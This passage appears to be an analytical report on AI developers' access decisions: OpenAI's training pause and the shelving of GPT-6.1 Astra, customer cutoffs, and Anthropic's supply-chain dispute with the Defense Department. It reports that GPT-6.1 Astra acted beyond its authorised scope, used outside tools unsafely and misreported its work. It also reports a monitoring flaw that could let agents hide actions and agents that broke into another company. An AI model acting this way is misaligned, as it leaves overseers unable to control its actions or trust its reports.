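OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting production safeguards, but they had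 not verified this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company had built the model to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

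In testing, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking for permission or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It also misreported what it had done. It scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify in the remarks reported in The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that kind of progress and safety.

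This hold is better evidence than the others that test results can change OpenAI's decisions. The news came out the day before the company's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been useful to announce. OpenAI also did not release the model a few weeks later with extra monitoring.

The framework's role is less certain. Its thresholds concern dangerous abilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behavior. The framework does require protection against misalignment for Critical models, so poor results could have weakened OpenAI's case for release. But Jain referred to a "bar" for scope and communication, and version 2 contains none. Nobody outside the company could have worked out beforehand that these two results would stop a launch.

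OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Subscribers to several ChatGPT plans could use both models in Codex and ChatGPT Work from the first day, and developers could also buy access (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI had not named the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on, so customers did not know which GPT-6.2 results to check.

InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both new models are rated Critical in cybersecurity and that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. It also said it was working to widen Daybreak, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). OpenAI had paused work in August over a possible Critical rating, but by November it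 was selling a Critical model for everyday use at a quarter of Astra's price per token.

### Did the framework hold Astra back?

OpenAI can argue that its system worked in August. The company found a dangerous ability before release, announced the finding within a day, and spent time and computing power on stronger protections. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". GPT-6 Astra went on sale with better resistance to jailbreaks than its predecessor and monitoring of every tool use. Ignoring the August finding would also have carried legal risk under California's SB 53.

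But the Hugging Face attack caused part of the delay. OpenAI tightened its training controls after the attack and only then found that Astra might be Critical. It would probably have paused some training even without a framework, because its agents had just broken into another company. The framework added a requirement for stronger safeguards on Astra in particular, even though Astra had played no part in the attack.

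The sceptical account explains the end of the hold better. OpenAI wrote the requirements for a Critical model, chose most of the tests and decided that Astra had passed, all within 27 days of the first warning. OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to its leadership, with oversight from a board committee. In its 1 September post, the company did not mention a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group or approval by any outside tester.

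OpenAI may have been right to decide quickly, because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February and waiting longer would have kept a useful tool from defenders. The speed is a problem mainly because there was no earlier standard to compare it with. If OpenAI had published the two requirements in 2025, with a measure of success for each, 27 days might have looked efficient. A customer reading the framework on 7 August could have predicted that OpenAI would add safeguards before releasing Astra, but not whether that would take three weeks or a year.

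## Customers cut off for competition, ownership or use

OpenAI held Astra back because of what the model could do. Developers have also cut off particular customers because of who owned them, whom they competed with or how they wanted to use a model, while selling the same model to everyone else. Developers have mostly done this through contracts and terms of service rather than safety frameworks.

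| Customer or group | Rule that existed beforehand | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in unsupported countries, 2024 | OpenAI's list of supported countries | About two weeks | OpenAI blocked their traffic |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | None that Anthropic cited | Less than five days | Access returned after a planned sale to OpenAI collapsed |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Ban on using Claude to build competing products | None known | OpenAI lost general access but could still run tests |
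| Companies with majority owners in unsupported countries, September 2025 | A ban based on location | None | Anthropic stopped selling to them |
| Cursor, August 2026 | OpenAI's right to cancel after a change of owner | 76 days | The cutoff never took effect |
| US Defense Department, 2026 | Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Not applicable | The department barred Anthropic from its supply chain, and two courts disagreed |

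### Windsurf

Windsurf made a coding tool that let programmers choose between several companies' models, including Claude. In spring 2025, news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it supplied directly, with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for all of it.

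Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that week that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers. The shortage could explain why Anthropic cut a customer's access, but only Windsurf's expected sale to OpenAI explains why it chose Windsurf. Anthropic did not publicly accuse Windsurf of breaking any term.

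Windsurf found some capacity through other companies that host Claude, and let its users connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought what remained of Windsurf and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. The timing suggests that Anthropic had cut access more because of the prospective owner than because of the shortage, which probably did not end in the same few weeks.

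### OpenAI's access to Claude

Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing models. WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access for breaking those terms. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude's answers with those of its own models on coding, writing and safety questions. An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5.

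OpenAI replied that developers routinely test each other's models, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. The dispute was about whether OpenAI was testing Claude or using it to build its own models. Comparing answers to find out how often Claude refused dangerous requests would have been ordinary safety research, but using Claude to help write parts of GPT-5 would probably have broken the terms. Anthropic published no evidence that would let an outsider judge how much of each OpenAI had done.

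Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The exception was real, since the two companies published results from tests of each other's models later that month. But Anthropic decided what counted as an evaluation, and a smaller, less prominent competitor might have found it harder to get the same access.

### Cursor and its new owner

OpenAI had a more specific right in its dispute with Cursor, a coding tool that had used its models for nearly four years. Their custom contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change in who controlled Cursor. SpaceX, run by Elon Musk, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the contract on 12 November.

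OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could choose an earlier cutoff date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. OpenAI also said it would not give Cursor any future models. This had a more immediate effect because OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owned both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI also said that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra.

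Musk's admission is good evidence for the concern about xAI, though it does not show that Cursor's staff did anything wrong. OpenAI also had other reasons to act. Musk had sued the company and lost in May, and OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument".

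After the cutoff, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor by connecting their own accounts or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. SpaceX's software would still have handled the models' answers, so the decision looks less like a response to a dangerous customer. OpenAI could reply that it could have monitored and closed each programmer's account, while a bulk contract put SpaceX between OpenAI and the users.

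Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, objected that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also quotes his estimate that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. The cutoff would therefore have inconvenienced Cursor, but it would have been more serious for customers who had built their work around those models.

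#### The reversal

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. This gives SpaceX more of OpenAI's models than Cursor had in August.

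OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how people could use its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both companies had made it possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

The protections may have resolved the complaint. If SpaceX agreed, for instance, to technical controls that stop it from training Grok on OpenAI's answers, the threat of a cutoff got OpenAI something it could not get from Musk's promises alone. TechCrunch, as reported by Clubic, speculated that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX wanted to keep a popular feature in a product it had just bought. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind, so a customer in a similar dispute cannot tell what it would have to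 offer.

### Countries and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of countries where customers may use their services, and mainland China is on neither. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers by email that from 9 July it would take further steps to block traffic from places not on its list to its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. Many Chinese developers had been getting around the existing rule, and some had built products that depended on OpenAI's models.

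Those developers had about two weeks to move. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered them discounts and help with switching. OpenAI's models also remained available to eligible Chinese customers through Microsoft's Azure, which operates under separate terms. The block therefore mostly changed how people in China could get the models rather than ending their access.

To restrict access by country, a developer can check internet addresses, payment details and phone numbers. A virtual private network can defeat the internet address check by making traffic appear to come from somewhere else. A company can avoid the restriction more thoroughly by setting up a subsidiary in a permitted country. If a Chinese technology company opens an office in Singapore, staff there have a real Singaporean address and bank account, so they will pass every location check.

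In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations whose owners subject them to control from places where it does not sell, wherever those organisations operate. The rule covers any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Anthropic said these parent companies could face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services, and might use Claude for military work or to train competing models. News reports said the rule took effect immediately. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

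#### How the ownership test works

The test is simple when one Chinese company owns 80 percent of a Singaporean one. It becomes harder when there is another company in between. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Malaysia. One way to measure indirect ownership is to multiply the shares:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36 percent

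The Malaysian software firm passes under this method. The other method checks for a majority at each step. The firm fails that test because the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. The US Treasury uses the step-by-step method for its sanctions, with a threshold of 50 percent or more. Anthropic's announcement did not specify a method, but the firm would probably fail either way because Anthropic's broader wording covers control.

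That broader wording also matters for companies below the threshold. A Chinese shareholder with 45 percent of a firm might control it by appointing most of its board. Three unrelated Chinese investors who each own 20 percent of a firm hold 60 percent in total but may never vote together. The 50 percent rule refers to ownership by companies, so it may not cover a firm whose Chinese founders live in Singapore and own it personally. Anthropic has to judge each case, and the firm cannot be sure of the result in advance.

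Ownership is also hard to verify. Company registers often list only the immediate shareholders, and shares can change hands after a customer signs up. Anthropic did not describe in its announcement how it would investigate owners or how a customer could challenge a mistake.

The rule concerns employers, not individual users, so a Chinese citizen who works for a French bank in Paris could still use Claude. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order would have barred the same person from Fable 5 because of their nationality.

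### The Defense Department and Anthropic's limits on use

In Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, the customer punished the developer for refusing to remove a restriction. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

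These positions are compatible for most military work, such as summarising documents or planning deliveries. They conflict when an operation is legal but prohibited by Anthropic's limits. The department did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful operations, for which elected officials and commanders are responsible. Anthropic wanted safeguards beyond the law against uses it considered unacceptable.

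The talks failed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation went further than cancelling a contract because it allowed the department to stop its contractors and their suppliers from using Claude on department work.

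#### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law known as FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
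| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

Both readings of the law can be correct because Congress worded the two statutes differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California decision rather than rejecting it. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because on the same basic facts one court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and the other found no connection.

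Much of the Washington case depended on the phrase "or otherwise manipulate" in FASCSA. It follows a list of other things a supplier might do to a product: sabotage it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or take data from it. Anthropic argued that the words before "manipulate" suggest it has to involve malice. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, also thought the law required malicious intent, but the majority disagreed. The wording gives each side some support. Sabotage is plainly hostile, but Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list when it could have applied it to all of them.

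The majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that researchers at one agency had received refusals from Claude when they asked it questions. It also accepted that Anthropic had warned the department about a possible operation that would break the company's terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation.

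The evidence for this fear was thin, though the fear is reasonable, since a commander cannot stop mid-battle to negotiate with a software supplier. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later fixed the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government model after delivery. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and on the fact that it could theoretically send updates, as any supplier of modern software can.

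Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The law requires the department to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, and the department had not done so. The majority called this a harmless error, noting that Anthropic had responded without changing Hegseth's mind and that the matter was urgent because war with Iran began within days. In an October filing, 17 former national security officials replied that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards. He made the announcement four days before the formal determination, which supports their account of the order, though his conclusion could still be defensible.

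#### What contractors face

The California injunction still blocks one designation, but the department can enforce the other. Contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* nevertheless advises them to treat the order as an active requirement. A company that makes aircraft parts may therefore need to check whether its engineers use Claude directly and whether any of its other software runs on Claude, even if this isn't advertised.

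On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

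The court had apparently not answered the rehearing request by 20 November. Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic kept its limits even though it lost government business and had to fight two lawsuits. Few developers have faced such expense over their restrictions. The ruling in Washington also makes it riskier to put such restrictions in writing, because the court counted Anthropic's reliance on its terms of use as evidence against the company. The former officials warned that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. The department could have avoided much of this problem by ending its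 contract and buying from another developer, without restricting what its contractors use.

### Permission to cut a customer off

Stricter safety commitments require a developer to hold a model back when a test or an incident meets a condition. The contract terms used against customers usually allow a developer to act but don't require it to. OpenAI had the right to cancel Cursor's contract but no duty to do so, so it could announce a cutoff, postpone it and finally expand SpaceX's access without breaking a promise.

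Contract terms are also quicker to apply. OpenAI had to test Astra, build safeguards and decide whether they were sufficient before releasing it, but it could act against Cursor as soon as it learned that the company had a new owner. The change of ownership was a clearer trigger than most of those in safety frameworks because anyone could check the date of the sale, though it was uncertain what OpenAI would do next.

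Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping this freedom. A customer secretly copying a model through distillation could use a long notice period to collect more answers. Proof may also come late, as it did when Musk testified about xAI. Exact rules are easier to get around, as with verified access; a Chinese parent company might reduce its stake from 51 to 49 percent. Computing power is limited, so a developer sometimes can't give every customer what it wants. American antitrust law also rarely forces a company to supply its competitors.

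A business that depends on an AI developer's models may also compete with that developer. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and both compete with the coding tools that use their models. A company that makes such a tool can pay its bills and follow every rule, then lose access because its shareholders decide to sell. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access before any sale had gone through, so a startup in that position has to worry that it could lose a supplier over even a rumour about a buyer.

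Developers have a much weaker case for cutting off a customer without warning when they object only to its owner. OpenAI accused SpaceX's businesses of breaking contracts but still gave Cursor 76 days' notice, while Anthropic made no such accusation against Windsurf and gave it less than five. Longer notice was evidently possible even when the supplier had little trust in the customer.

Cursor could plan better than Windsurf because its contract with OpenAI covered a change of owner. This weakens Truell's complaint, since his company had agreed that OpenAI could leave after a sale. Cursor's customers had not seen that contract. They learned of the cutoff in August, and some may have spent the autumn moving to other tools before OpenAI decided in December that Cursor could keep the models.
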